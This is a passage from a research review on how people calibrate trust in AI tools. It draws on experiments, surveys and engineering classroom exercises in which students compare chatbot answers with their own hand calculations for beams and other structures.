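If an engineer notices only a quarter of the errors made by a tool that is right 80% of the time, it will seem to her to be right 95% of the time. If she keeps noticing errors at that rate, another thousand answers will make her more confident in the 95% estimate but bring her no closer to the true 80%. If she notices no errors, the tool will seem perfect, and each wrong answer will raise her trust in it as much as a right one.

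Whether trust rises or falls also depends on what the engineer expected. After catching all 20 errors, she should trust the tool less if she had expected it to be right 95% of the time, and more if she had expected 60%. This may partly explain why Shah and colleagues' students split as they did. Among those whose trust stayed the same during the project, 29% said that Copilot had performed as expected.

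In *Examining Factors of Human-AI Trust*, Zhou and Xu (2025) tested what people learn from errors they can see. They had 24 students at Chang'an University in China lift objects with a remote-controlled toy tower crane 132 centimetres tall. A tablet beside the students simulated a monitoring system that sounds an alarm when someone enters the danger area. At each alarm, the student checked the screen to see whether a worker really was passing below, then rated the system's reliability from 1 to 10 based on everything seen so far. Each student went through 18 alarms over three sessions. Zhou and Xu assigned each student by lot to a system in which either one in three or two in three alarms were false.

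Trust averaged 7.11 in the group with fewer false alarms and 5.12 in the other (*t* = 4.155, *p* < 0.001). The gap is very large, at about 1.7 standard deviations, but with 12 students in each group the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 3.0 points. Students' prior opinions of such systems made no detectable difference, with an average of 6.16 among those who began more favourable and 6.07 among the rest. However, those prior opinions differed little, and none of the students had used such a system before.

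Zhou and Xu assigned the error rates at random, so selection can't explain the result. People who see a tool's errors do adjust their trust to its accuracy, at least enough to tell a fairly good system from a poor one. However, the experiment measured only ratings of trust, and its conditions were ideal for learning because every error showed up within seconds and could be confirmed at a glance. All the errors were also false alarms. When a tool understates a bending moment, the error is more like an alarm that fails to sound, and nothing prompts the engineer to check.

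In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared people who found out the right answers with people who didn't. Participants in their four experiments answered 30 difficult questions, half of them on physics. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, and answered those five again. The researchers instructed some AI advisers to argue for the correct answer every time and others to argue for the wrong one.

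When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, though the paper treats the two as equally persuasive. These figures measure reliance, because they record participants' final answers. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors, rather than growing gradually as the AI built a good record.

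Five conversations give users little experience with a tool, and few engineering tools argue for wrong answers on purpose. But the result fits the arithmetic above, and it suggests that the value of experience depends on how often users find out what was right. Unlike a student whose homework is marked, an engineer may wait years for any sign of a mistake, or never get one. The designer of the floor beam sized for 30 kilonewton-metres instead of 45 would count that calculation as one of the tool's successes if the beam carried everyday loads without trouble. It might do so, because floors seldom bear their full design load and safety factors can cover some of the shortfall.

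### Familiarity with the task

The idea that familiarity can either raise or lower trust predates the spread of chatbots. *Adopting AI: How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Respondents rated their support for self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence on a four-point scale, so the surveys measured approval of adopting each technology, not belief that it would give a correct result.

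The evidence linking familiarity to trust comes from an index from 0 to 5, based on people's use of AI and their answers to two knowledge questions. Compared with a low score, a high score was associated with 9% more support for self-driving vehicles, 10% more for autonomous surgery and 6% more for cyber defence. The index had no significant link with support for weapons. Few people had much experience with AI at the time, and 65% scored 0 or 1.

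The "contempt" in the paper's title refers to an effect of familiarity with the task rather than with AI. The hypothesis was that people who drive themselves would resist giving up control, while people who already let others drive them would object less. The evidence supports the second part fairly well. Among respondents who had never used a ride-sharing app before the pandemic, 42% supported self-driving vehicles, compared with over 60% in every group that had. The evidence on drivers is much weaker. People with a driving licence averaged 2.37 for support and people without one 2.52, but only 123 people had no licence, and the difference was not statistically significant.

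An engineer who has done her own beam calculations for twenty years is in much the same position as the licensed driver. She might be slow to hand those calculations over to an AI tool no matter how often she uses it for emails, and asking how often she uses AI would not reveal why. The survey answers make this reluctance plausible but do not demonstrate it. They also do not show whether it would come from attachment to her own methods or from knowing how such calculations go wrong.

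Horowitz and colleagues also analysed the parts of their index separately, and found that the questions about using AI accounted for much more of its link with support than the knowledge questions did. Answers to the knowledge questions had no significant relationship with support for any of the four technologies, though the researchers suspect that those questions were too hard. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 students in the UK, found more trust among frequent users but less among students who said they understood how language models work.

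## Understanding how AI works, and courses that teach it

The students in the UK survey, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, came from the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them from computer science. They rated their overall trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5 and answered separate questions about how often they used it and how well they understood language models.

| Group | Students | Average trust |
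|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT more than once a week | 75 | 3.43 |
| Used it about once a week or less | 40 | 2.85 |
| Said they understood how language models work | 46 | 3.06 |
| Said they did not, or were unsure | 69 | 3.35 |
| Called themselves highly familiar with language models | 58 | 3.21 |
| Reported low or moderate familiarity | 57 | 3.25 |

Use and understanding each predicted trust when the researchers put both into one model along with familiarity. But the gap for understanding is only 0.29 points, half the gap for use, and it is barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The researchers compared trust across five characteristics, and a standard correction for five tests would require a *p* value below 0.01, which only the result for use meets.

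Other results from the same survey also make the link between understanding and trust look weak. Students who said they understood language models did not rate ChatGPT's expertise or predictability significantly lower than other students did, though people with technical knowledge should have more reason to doubt those qualities. Computer science students, who presumably knew more than the rest, trusted ChatGPT about as much as the rest did (3.29 compared with 3.11, *p* = 0.31).

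One student the researchers interviewed, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, said he was cautious because he knew how the models work. He also said he stopped trusting ChatGPT with complex questions after he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. People can check references this way without knowing what a language model is.

### Why knowledge might make people cautious

Learning how AI works could plausibly make people more cautious. They would find out how it fails, come to think errors are more likely, and so accept fewer of its answers. This argument depends on every step being true.

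Learning how a language model works helps engineers anticipate some kinds of failure. Someone who knows that it generates text from patterns will not be surprised if it invents a formula. But this knowledge gives only a general warning, and an engineer still needs statics to find the particular mistake in the floor-beam answer.

People may also fail to apply a general warning to a specific case. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 students, mostly from computer science and data programmes at a US university. The students rated their concern about twelve named risks of AI from 1 to 5. They then read descriptions of ten applications, such as a tool that predicts medical conditions, and rated how risky each one was and how willing they were to adopt it. The descriptions did not name the risks.

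Computing and data students were more concerned than other students about the named risks, but they did not see significantly more risk in the applications and were more willing to adopt them. For example, lack of transparency as a named risk worried computer science students most (4.10), followed by data students (3.79) and the others (3.22). But when the example was the medical tool, the other students saw the most risk (3.65), followed by computer science students (3.38) and data students (2.85).

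The comparison group had only 23 students, and many of the risks, such as job losses, have nothing to do with wrong answers. The survey also can't show whether the courses changed the students' views or whether people who like AI choose to study it. Still, its results fit poorly with the idea that technical education makes people reluctant to use AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

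An engineer can learn about more kinds of AI error and still come to expect fewer errors. Suppose she assumes that chatbots get 30% of truss problems wrong. She then takes a course that covers misread diagrams and invented clauses, and also learns that the best model now gets 3% of a set of truss problems wrong. She now expects fewer errors, so if she previously rejected half of the tool's answers, she should accept more of them.

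### Tested knowledge and willingness to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested what people knew about AI instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge. Their multiple-choice tests covered topics such as where companies use AI and how it works. They define receptivity as a person's inclination to use AI, which differs from trust in its answers.

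In one of their seven studies, 1,000 people took a 17-question test. Those with higher scores rated AI as more capable of tasks such as writing a news article, driving a car and piloting a plane, and feared its effect on humanity less. Yet they were slightly less receptive to AI products (*p* = 0.024). Since they rated AI as more capable, an expectation of errors doesn't explain their reluctance.

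Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because they feel more awe. Someone who knows little about AI may think that a program needs a sense of humour to predict whether a joke is funny, so the program seems magical and they want to use it. Someone who knows that the program matches patterns feels less awe. In the studies that measured these feelings, people with lower test scores did find AI more magical, and in a statistical analysis, this accounted for part of their greater receptivity. The analysis relies on correlations, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

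The basic finding appeared in several groups. Among 234 US undergraduates who took a 25-question test, each extra correct answer went with a fall of 0.05 points, on a five-point scale, in how much of their writing assignments they would give to AI, or about half a point for ten more correct answers. In a representative US sample of 1,006 people, the fall was 0.10 points per correct answer on a seven-point scale, for tasks such as designing a business plan or inventing a recipe.

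Another study suggests that using AI often doesn't necessarily make people more knowledgeable about it than others. Among 401 online workers, those who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked four groups whether people who know more about AI would want to use it more, between 64% and 74% predicted that they would.

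None of this concerned calculations, and the pattern changes for tasks that resemble them. When 1,099 people compared AI with a human for 26 tasks, the link between low literacy and receptivity was weaker for tasks that other people had rated as more objective. In the last study, which used ten tasks, preference for AI fell by 0.12 points with each extra correct answer for tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotion, but rose by 0.08 points for tasks that needed qualities people share with machines, such as logic or computation.

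If calculating a bending moment belongs with the second group, engineers who know more about AI should be more willing to let an AI do it, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. This may not hold for every tool, because a chatbot that discusses a beam in fluent English may impress some people in a way that a beam program does not. Participants in these comparisons also stated a preference between an AI and a person. They had no right or wrong answers to accept or reject, so their choices don't show overreliance or underreliance.

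### A curve in place of a straight line

Horowitz and Kahn, who also worked on the survey about self-driving vehicles, suspected that people's reliance on AI rises and then falls as they learn about it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, those who know a little to think they understand it and rely on it too much, and those who know a lot to recognise when to question it.

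Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used a set of identifying features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

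They also measured each participant's background in AI. They tested knowledge with a two-question quiz. Familiarity meant having heard or read about AI, and experience meant having programmed or having used applications that the person recognised as AI. The table gives the estimated chance that a person switched answers after advice from the AI.

| Measure of background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
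|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and use) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These percentages come from fitted curves. For the combined score *B*, which runs from 0 to 1, the equation is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = k + 1.289\,B - 1.547\,B^2$$

where *P* is the chance of switching and *k* stands for everything else in the model, such as age and the difficulty of the round. The positive term makes the curve rise at first, and the squared term eventually pulls it down. It peaks where *B* is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42.

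The average score was only 0.23, and about three-quarters of people scored below 0.31, so on this curve most people were in the range where more background in AI goes with more switching. The plain averages, which don't adjust for the other variables, peak earlier, close to the average score. The 16% in the bottom row is the equation's result for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as the 20% for people with no background in AI.

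The study offers fair evidence that the best-informed people switch less than those in the middle, but little evidence that they switch less than people who know nothing. Data on the best-informed were also scarce, as only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

A lower rate of switching isn't necessarily an improvement, because some of the AI's advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring discernment in a further analysis of people who had done poorly in the practice rounds. They counted how often these people switched answers on the AI's advice, either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. About half of these switches were improvements among those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that the better-informed chose more carefully which advice to take, although the analysis covers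 only one group and doesn't count correct advice they turned down.

How often people switched after AI advice also varied with their skill at the task. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched 18% of the time, and those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time. That difference is about as large as the rise and fall in the table.

### Thinking one understands

Horowitz and Kahn attribute their curve to a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) describe as a bias that leads less competent people to overestimate their own skill. On this account, people in the middle of the curve rely on AI because they think they understand it better than they do. Horowitz and Kahn found the curve in their data, but overconfidence is a guess at its cause, because they did not ask people how much they thought they knew and compare the answers with their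 quiz scores.

Engineering students are often confident that they understand AI. *Student Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Relevance for Professional Preparation* (Camarillo, Lee and Swan, 2024) reports 37 survey responses from students at the University of the Pacific in California, nearly all in civil engineering. Of these students, 92% were confident that they understood AI, although 65% had never used it for an assignment and 46% said they knew little about its use in civil engineering. The survey did not test their knowledge, so it can't show how many were wrong, but Camarillo and colleagues still advise teachers to challenge that confidence. The survey is small and predates much of the spread of AI in universities. It does show that asking students whether they understand AI may reveal little, because when nearly everyone says yes, the answers can't separate those who understand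 it from those who don't.

The same problem affects the UK survey. The 46 students who said they understood language models probably included some who did and some who only thought they did. If the students who overrated their knowledge were also quick to trust AI, they would have raised the group's average trust and hidden some of the caution of those who did understand. If they instead liked to appear sceptical, they could have produced the whole difference in trust. A survey would need both a self-rating and a test to tell these possibilities apart.

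### What AI courses for engineers teach

An engineering student can pass a course on AI without writing a prompt. In *Exploring the Promise and Potential Pitfalls of AI in Structural Engineering*, Clayton (2026) notes that civil engineering programmes that include AI have mostly taught students to develop and use models for parts of the design process, or to use AI as a study aid. One example she showed her own class was a guide to building a tool that classifies how rough the ground is from images. Structural engineers need that classification because buildings and trees slow the wind near the ground, so a tower on an open coast has to resist more wind than the same tower in a suburb.

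Building such a tool teaches several things about AI that a person could miss in years of using a chatbot. Students might start with 1,000 site photographs that an engineer has already classified, train the model on 800 and keep back 200. The model might then classify 98% of the training photographs correctly, but only 80% of the 200 they kept back. The 80% is the better guide to how the model will do on a new site, because it may have memorised details of the photographs it trained on.

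Even the 80% applies only to sites like those in the photographs. If they all came from cities and suburbs, the test would not show how well the model classifies open coast, where mistaking the site for a suburb would make the calculated wind load too low. A course may also cover explainability, meaning methods for finding out what a model's result depends on. Students might discover that their model classifies the ground by the colour of the sky, which happened to match the right category in most of their photographs. They would then have reason to doubt the model even where it scored well.

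A lesson in prompting instead teaches students to give a chatbot the span, loads, supports and units, and to ask it to list its assumptions. This can make answers more accurate, as naming Hong Kong in the prompt did for Grok-4 in the fire-code test. It can also justify more trust if the student's prompts do prevent errors. But the student does not learn how often the tool is still wrong. A student who has built a model is more likely to ask what problems the tool was tested on and how similar they were to her own.

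That habit is useful with chatbots too, but much of the rest carries over less well. Students can measure an image classifier's accuracy because it does one job, whereas no single test covers every calculation a chatbot will attempt. Neither course teaches statics, so a student could do well in both and still accept an answer of 30 for the floor beam.

Clayton thinks courses on building AI models have a place but argues that they are not enough, because most structural engineers will use AI software developed by others. She compares this with finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into many small pieces and solves for all of them together. Engineers may study the method behind such programs, but in practice they mostly have to judge a commercial program's results.

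Her own lessons took three or four meetings of an introductory structural engineering course with about 24 students. A practising engineer described how their firm used AI, and the class then judged uses of it against a code of ethics for engineers. In one case, an engineer uses AI to design a floor that she could design herself, only more slowly. In another, an engineer asks AI which checks apply to a type of structure that he has never designed. The code requires engineers to work only within their competence, and the second engineer may be unable to recognise a missing check.

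The students valued the lessons and said they became more aware of what AI could do and what could go wrong. Clayton concludes that students have to stop treating AI as an expert helper and become the experts who check its output. Her evidence is the students' written work and comments, which can show what they thought they had learned but not whether the lessons changed which AI answers they accept. Testing that would require comparing them with students who had not had the lessons, using AI answers known to be right or wrong.

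### Comparing trained and untrained people

A study of US Army cadets comes closer to such a comparison, though it used the aircraft test rather than an engineering task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, who took the test in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. All West Point cadets receive some teaching about AI, along with military training.

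The cadets knew more about AI than the public, with an average quiz score of 0.53 compared with 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups' general trust in AI was nearly the same, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public. Among the public, however, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points. This supports the idea that knowing more about AI makes its errors seem more likely, but in Tully and colleagues' study, people who knew more about AI thought it more capable.

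Cadets also changed their answers less often than the public, in 6.5% of cases compared with 11.6%. (The paper's summary tables give higher figures, 14% and 23%, in a similar proportion.) Whether the adviser was an AI or a human, cadets paid more attention than the public to how the researchers described it. When told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, cadets switched 8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

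Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. It might be at work, where a well-tested tool is usually more accurate than an untested one. But in the experiment, the researchers set the adviser's description independently of whether its advice was correct, so a cadet who followed the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to get good advice. Considering a tool's record is sensible, but it is a different skill from spotting a wrong answer.

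The difference is also hard to attribute to the AI teaching. In the practice rounds, before anyone gave them advice, the cadets classified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about what guessing between two options would achieve. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have less reason to change their answers, whatever they know about AI. The cadets had also chosen a military career and won places at a selective academy, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample.

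The groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds because identifying aircraft had not become any easier, but this doesn't address changes in people's attitudes to AI. They accept that some of the cadets' greater background in AI comes from the extra three years, and that they can't prove that training caused the difference.

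Random assignment would remove most of these problems, as it would in studies of frequent use. A university could draw lots to decide which engineering students take an AI course this term and which take it next term, and test both groups before the second group starts the course. A study that trained everyone and varied only the AI's errors could show that trained people still accept wrong answers, but not whether they would have accepted more without the training.

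The test would have to include correct calculations as well as wrong ones. If the course cut acceptance of wrong calculations from 60% to 40%, but also of correct ones from 90% to 70%, students would have become more suspicious of every answer and no better at telling which were wrong.

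## Classroom exercises that compare AI answers with hand calculations

Some engineering teachers have their students test an AI tool on problems from their own subject, whereas a course on AI teaches how such tools fail in general. In the usual exercise, a student solves a problem by hand, gives the same problem to a chatbot and compares the answers. Students complete a survey before and after the exercise, and researchers treat the difference between the two as a change in opinion.

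Comparing an AI answer with a hand calculation gives students a second answer to check against, which everyday use often doesn't. A student who calculates a bending moment of 45 kilonewton-metres in a floor beam will notice if the chatbot returns 30. But the comparison shows only that the answers differ. A student who wrongly assumes rigid supports may get 30 by hand and blame the chatbot when it correctly returns 45. Swenty, Dymond and colleagues (2026) studied 194 students in *Student Use of Generative AI in Structural Engineering* and found that on three-quarters of the questions, students reached the correct answer more often with AI than by hand. To find out which answer is wrong, students need a third source, such as a marked solution or a measurement.

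Survey results can also change for reasons other than the exercise. Over a semester, students learn more about structures, companies release new models, and some students skip the second survey. Researchers can't separate these influences from the effect of the exercise unless they survey a similar group that doesn't do it.

### Three kinds of beam problem at Limerick

Higgins, Quilligan and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Students' Perceptions*, tried the exercise with 41 second-year civil engineering students at the University of Limerick in Ireland. The first kind of problem was to decide whether a structure was stable and whether it was statically determinate, meaning that the equations of equilibrium are enough to find the forces at its supports. The floor beam has three unknown support forces and three equations of equilibrium, so it is determinate. A third support at mid-span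 would add a fourth unknown and make it indeterminate.

The second kind required a sketch of a loaded beam's deflected shape, which is the shape it bends into. The third was beam analysis, in which students calculate the support forces and then the shear forces and bending moments along the beam.

After the exercise, 33 students answered a reflective survey. Twenty-eight had used the free version of ChatGPT and four had used the paid version. The students reported whether the tool had understood each problem and whether its solution was accurate.

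| Problem | Said the tool understood it | Said the tool solved it accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and determinacy | 79% | 68% |
| Deflected shape | 55% | 28% |
| Beam analysis | 61% | 28% |

These percentages come from the students' own judgements, so a student with a wrong hand calculation could have marked a correct AI answer as wrong. Still, their comments describe recognisable faults. Five students wrote that the tool used the right method for the beam analysis but got the numbers wrong, and others that it gave correct support forces but then wrong diagrams.

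In the surveys before and after the exercise, students also rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements about what AI can do.

| AI can... | Change in average agreement | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether a structure is stable | +0.70 | 0.001 |
| Assess whether it is determinate | +0.65 | 0.005 |
| Find the main shear forces and bending moments in a determinate beam | −0.20 | 0.454 |
| Calculate a beam's deflections | +0.26 | 0.272 |
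| Sketch a beam's deflected shape | 0.00 | 0.997 |

Only 22 students completed the final survey, and Higgins and colleagues compared their average with that of all 41 students before the exercise. If the 22 had been more favourable to AI from the start, the average could have risen without anyone changing their mind. But to produce the whole rise of 0.70, they would have had to start about 1.5 points above the other 19, a large gap on a five-point scale. A more enthusiastic group would also probably have given higher ratings on all five statements, but the ratings rose significantly only for the kind of problem that most students said the tool had solved.

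This is the best evidence from these exercises that students can learn to trust a tool on one task without trusting it on another, which Lee and See call functional specificity. The evidence is weaker on whether students lost trust where the tool failed. About 59% said it had failed at beam analysis, but their rating of its ability to do this hardly fell. They may have expected it to fail, but Higgins and colleagues report only the changes in the ratings, not the averages needed to check this. With so few students, the result for beam analysis is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of 0.3.

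### Two groups at Penn State

Solnosky (2026), in *Student Successes and Struggles when Adopting Text-based AI Activities*, studied two structural design courses at Pennsylvania State University. One had 38 students who planned to become structural engineers. The other had 60 students specialising in mechanical systems, lighting and electrical systems, or construction. Most students in both courses were in the fourth year of a five-year architectural engineering programme. In the structural engineering group, 34 students answered the survey, but only 19 in the other group did.

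The AI lessons took three class days in the structural course and parts of four days in the other course. Instructors explained what AI is, how to write prompts and how chatbots invent information. They also demonstrated several chatbots on tasks such as finding loads, laying out a structure and calculating the strength of its parts. Students saw examples of AI succeeding and failing but learned little about the technical reasons, because the instructors did not teach the theory behind the models.

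Both courses then replaced some of their older assignments with four sets of AI activities, which became more open-ended as they went on.

| Set | Task | Intended use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse beams, trusses and cross-sections, as in an earlier course | Solve the problems alongside hand calculations, then review the AI's work |
| 2 | Lay out beams, girders and columns for a floor with complicated geometry | Get ideas and advice on good practice |
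| 3 | Repair a floor design that doesn't work, within technical limits | Get help with the redesign and its calculations |
| 4 | Choose a replacement for a deficient structure when several solutions could work | Explore the options and weigh conflicting aims |

Only Set 1 closely follows the usual exercise of comparing AI answers with hand calculations. Solnosky focuses on Sets 1 and 4, which were nearly the same in both courses, although the structural students did Set 4 outside class and those in the other course did it as a quiz.

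Before and after the course, students rated themselves on a five-point scale against 21 statements adapted from an AI literacy questionnaire. Among the statements about applying and using AI, some average ratings rose and others fell.

| Self-rating | Structural students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing and understanding AI | 3.70 to 3.94 | 3.75 to 4.03 |
| Applying and using AI | 3.44 to 3.19 | 3.12 to 3.59 |
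| Self-efficacy, including resisting AI's influence | 4.03 to 4.10 | 3.65 to 3.87 |

Solnosky gives the other students' rise in applying AI as 0.28, but the two averages differ by 0.47. Solnosky reports no significance tests, and fewer than a third of the students in that course took the survey, so the rise could easily come from a few enthusiastic students. The structural students' fall of about a quarter of a point is also hard to interpret. In both groups, more students agreed after the course that they could operate AI applications well in structural work, so the structural students must have become less confident on other statements.

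These statements are about students' own abilities. On separate questions about trust in AI, the structural students became noticeably more distrustful. The other students' answers were mixed, and their trust rose on some questions, including those about mathematical solutions and recommendations for analysis problems. Overall, distrust was more common than trust. "Distrust" and "highly distrust" together made up more than half of the answers to many questions, and students rarely chose the highest level of trust.

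One result suggests caution about all the survey answers. More students said they had "never tried" using AI to solve technical problems after a course that included AI assignments than before it, especially in the structural group. Solnosky suggests that mixed success explains this, but students who had mixed success would still have tried it. Perhaps some students thought the question was about voluntary use, or different students answered the two surveys.

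### Whether the Penn State students trusted AI too much

According to the abstract of Solnosky's paper, both groups trusted AI results "beyond what would be expected of a professional engineer." The trust ratings suggest the opposite, and the study did not include professional engineers for comparison. The abstract cites two papers about students' trust in AI and reliance on it to support the claim, but those papers can't show how much the Penn State students trusted AI.

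The students' work on Set 1 doesn't show much overreliance either. Solnosky classified their errors and attributed none directly to AI. No student relied solely on AI when their own calculation gave a different result. Depending on the problem, 23% to 49% of the structural students and 17% to 51% of the others revised their prompts, most often to get a better or more correct answer. This suggests that many did not simply accept the first answer.

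Still, 39% of the non-structural students' work on the stress problem showed blind copying, meaning that students adopted some or all of the AI's result. On the beam problem, blind copying was below 23% in both groups. Copying a correct answer is not overreliance, so copying could be common even if it caused no errors. Some errors may also have come from AI but looked like the students' own, because a wrong stress looks much the same on the page whether the student or the chatbot calculated it.

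The abstract's claim fits Set 4 better. In one part, students proposed structures to replace part of a waffle slab, a concrete floor with a grid of ribs underneath, and listed the advantages and disadvantages of each. Some included illogical or irrelevant points from the AI. This is close to overreliance, although a listed point can be weak without being plainly wrong. The same students could distrust a chatbot's numbers and still copy its list, perhaps because nothing in the list contradicted their own calculations. Solnosky's evidence therefore supports a warning about relying uncritically on AI for open-ended tasks, but not the claim that both groups trusted AI too much overall.

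The students' marks are inconclusive. In Set 1, structural and non-structural students both averaged 92.4% on shear and moment diagrams. The non-structural students did better on trusses (91.0% vs. 81.6%) and stresses (82.5% vs. 72.4%), but they had attended a review session that the structural students hadn't, and neither course had a group that worked without AI.

Some of the marks for Set 4 also appear to contain an arithmetic error. Solnosky reports averages of 50% to 56% for the lists of advantages and disadvantages and for the design process, and calls them unexpectedly low. The ratings in the same table imply averages of about 79% to 90%, so students probably did much better on these parts than the paper suggests.

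### Other ways to run the exercise

Sun's *AI in the Engineering Classroom* describes an optional assignment in an environmental engineering laboratory course at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte in autumn 2024. Students gave an AI tool an earlier assignment on averages, standard deviations and outliers, and then judged its answers. Their teacher had already marked the earlier work, which made it easier for them to tell which answer was wrong.

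Most students were sceptical at first, and many had never used an AI tool. They were impressed by how often AI was right and how clearly it explained its answers, but they also found simple arithmetic errors. Some saw it make up data for questions that had no answer, and different students got different answers from the same tool. Sun says the students became better at verifying calculations, but gives no figures and doesn't describe any test of this. The students who volunteered for extra credit may also have differed from the rest of the class.

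*An Aeroelasticity Experiential Learning Activity with AI-Driven Comparative Analysis and Evaluation* (Hodgkinson, 2025) describes an exercise in which aerospace students at the University of Colorado Boulder predicted how far a small wing would bend in a wind tunnel and compared their work with uncorrected solutions from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Hodgkinson gave every student the same AI solutions, so differences between tools or prompts could not affect the comparison.

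One student noticed that the AI's code placed the centre of every load at the same point. That is right for a rectangular load but not for a triangular one, whose centre lies nearer its heavier end, so the AI's results agreed with the student's only for the rectangular load. Another student traced a disagreement about the uncertainty in airspeed to an extra factor of one-half in the AI's derivatives. Correcting it made the two results match.

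Other students were less thorough. One generally kept their own results when they differed from the AI's, "because I understood how I arrived at my results." Understanding a calculation helps in finding its errors but does not show that it is right. Hodgkinson received reflections from 97 of the 315 students and chose not to report counts, so it is unclear how many traced an error to its source and how many simply preferred their own answer.

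*Bridging Conceptual Gaps in Applied Statics through ChatGPT-Supported Learning* (Buyones-Gonzalez and Quezada-Espinoza, 2026) describes a course in Chile in which 23 construction engineering students solved problems by hand and entered the same problems into ChatGPT a week later. At the end of the course, 15 students described a positive change in how they saw AI tools, five reported no change, and three had reservations, such as that ChatGPT could help but did not always give correct results. A typical positive change was from seeing AI as a machine that gives answers to seeing it as a help with reasoning. This change did not require trust in the tool's calculations, and some students who made it still doubted them.

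The researchers asked students only at the end how their opinions had changed, so the answers depend on students' memory of their earlier opinions. The study had a comparison group of 33 students from the previous year, but compared only course results, which reflect how much statics the students learned rather than how well they judged AI. The students who used ChatGPT had a higher average grade (4.9 compared with 4.3), but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.060).

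*Integrating Artificial Intelligence Across the Engineering Curriculum* (Miar and Motaref, 2026) covers four courses at the University of Connecticut and the University of Hartford, two of which included exercises that compared AI answers with hand calculations. In the mechanics of materials course, 38 of about 120 students chose to do at least one AI activity, and about two-thirds of their submissions were such comparisons. In the reinforced concrete course, 22 of 50 students took part and found that AI often used the wrong tables, equations or criteria from the American concrete code, and misread dimensions in drawings.

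In a survey after the activities, 60% of students in a first-year design course agreed that they could detect conceptual errors in AI solutions, as did 81% in mechanics of materials and 100% in two courses taken mostly by final-year students. Miar and Motaref conclude that the activities improved students' ability to evaluate AI and that confidence grows with academic maturity.

The survey can't support the first conclusion, because it had no earlier round for comparison and did not test students' ability. The second is plausible, but the courses also differed in subject, and the first-year students mainly used AI for code and wiring. Only 43 students responded across the four courses, including 11 from mechanics of materials. Written reflections from that course suggest less confidence than the ratings do, because many students had trouble telling whether their own answer or the AI's was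 correct.

### Why trust rises in one group and falls in another

The same exercise can raise one student's trust in a chatbot and lower another's, because students start with different expectations. Suppose one student expects the chatbot to be right 50% of the time and another expects 90%, and each gives that expectation as much weight as ten earlier answers. Both then see ten new answers, of which seven are right. The first student's estimate rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the second's falls to 16 out of 20, or 80%. Both estimates are now closer to the 70% the chatbot got right in the exercise.

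This fits the account from Charlotte, where students who had doubted AI were impressed when it was often right. It doesn't fully explain the Penn State results, because students who see the same evidence should move closer together in their estimates without changing order. On the scale for applying AI, the structural students started 0.32 points above the others and finished 0.40 below them. That scale measures students' confidence in their own abilities, so the comparison is loose, but the reversal suggests the two groups had different experiences.

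One difference between the courses may have been the errors students saw. The instructors reported that structural students quickly became sceptical after the first demonstration, which showed the AI guessing at mathematics. The instructors also saw scepticism grow in the other course after demonstrations of mixed accuracy, although those students accepted AI as a source of information and ideas. But in the survey, those students' trust in AI's mathematical solutions rose. The 19 respondents may not have been typical of the 60 students, or their scepticism may have faded by the end of the course.

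The choice of problems matters for the same reason. A teacher can pick problems that a chatbot gets wrong to warn students, or ones it gets right to encourage them. Students can learn from either set, but neither shows them how often the tool will be right in their later work. The Limerick study is useful here because the same students judged several kinds of problem. If they had tried only stability problems, they might have formed a higher opinion of AI for structural analysis in general.

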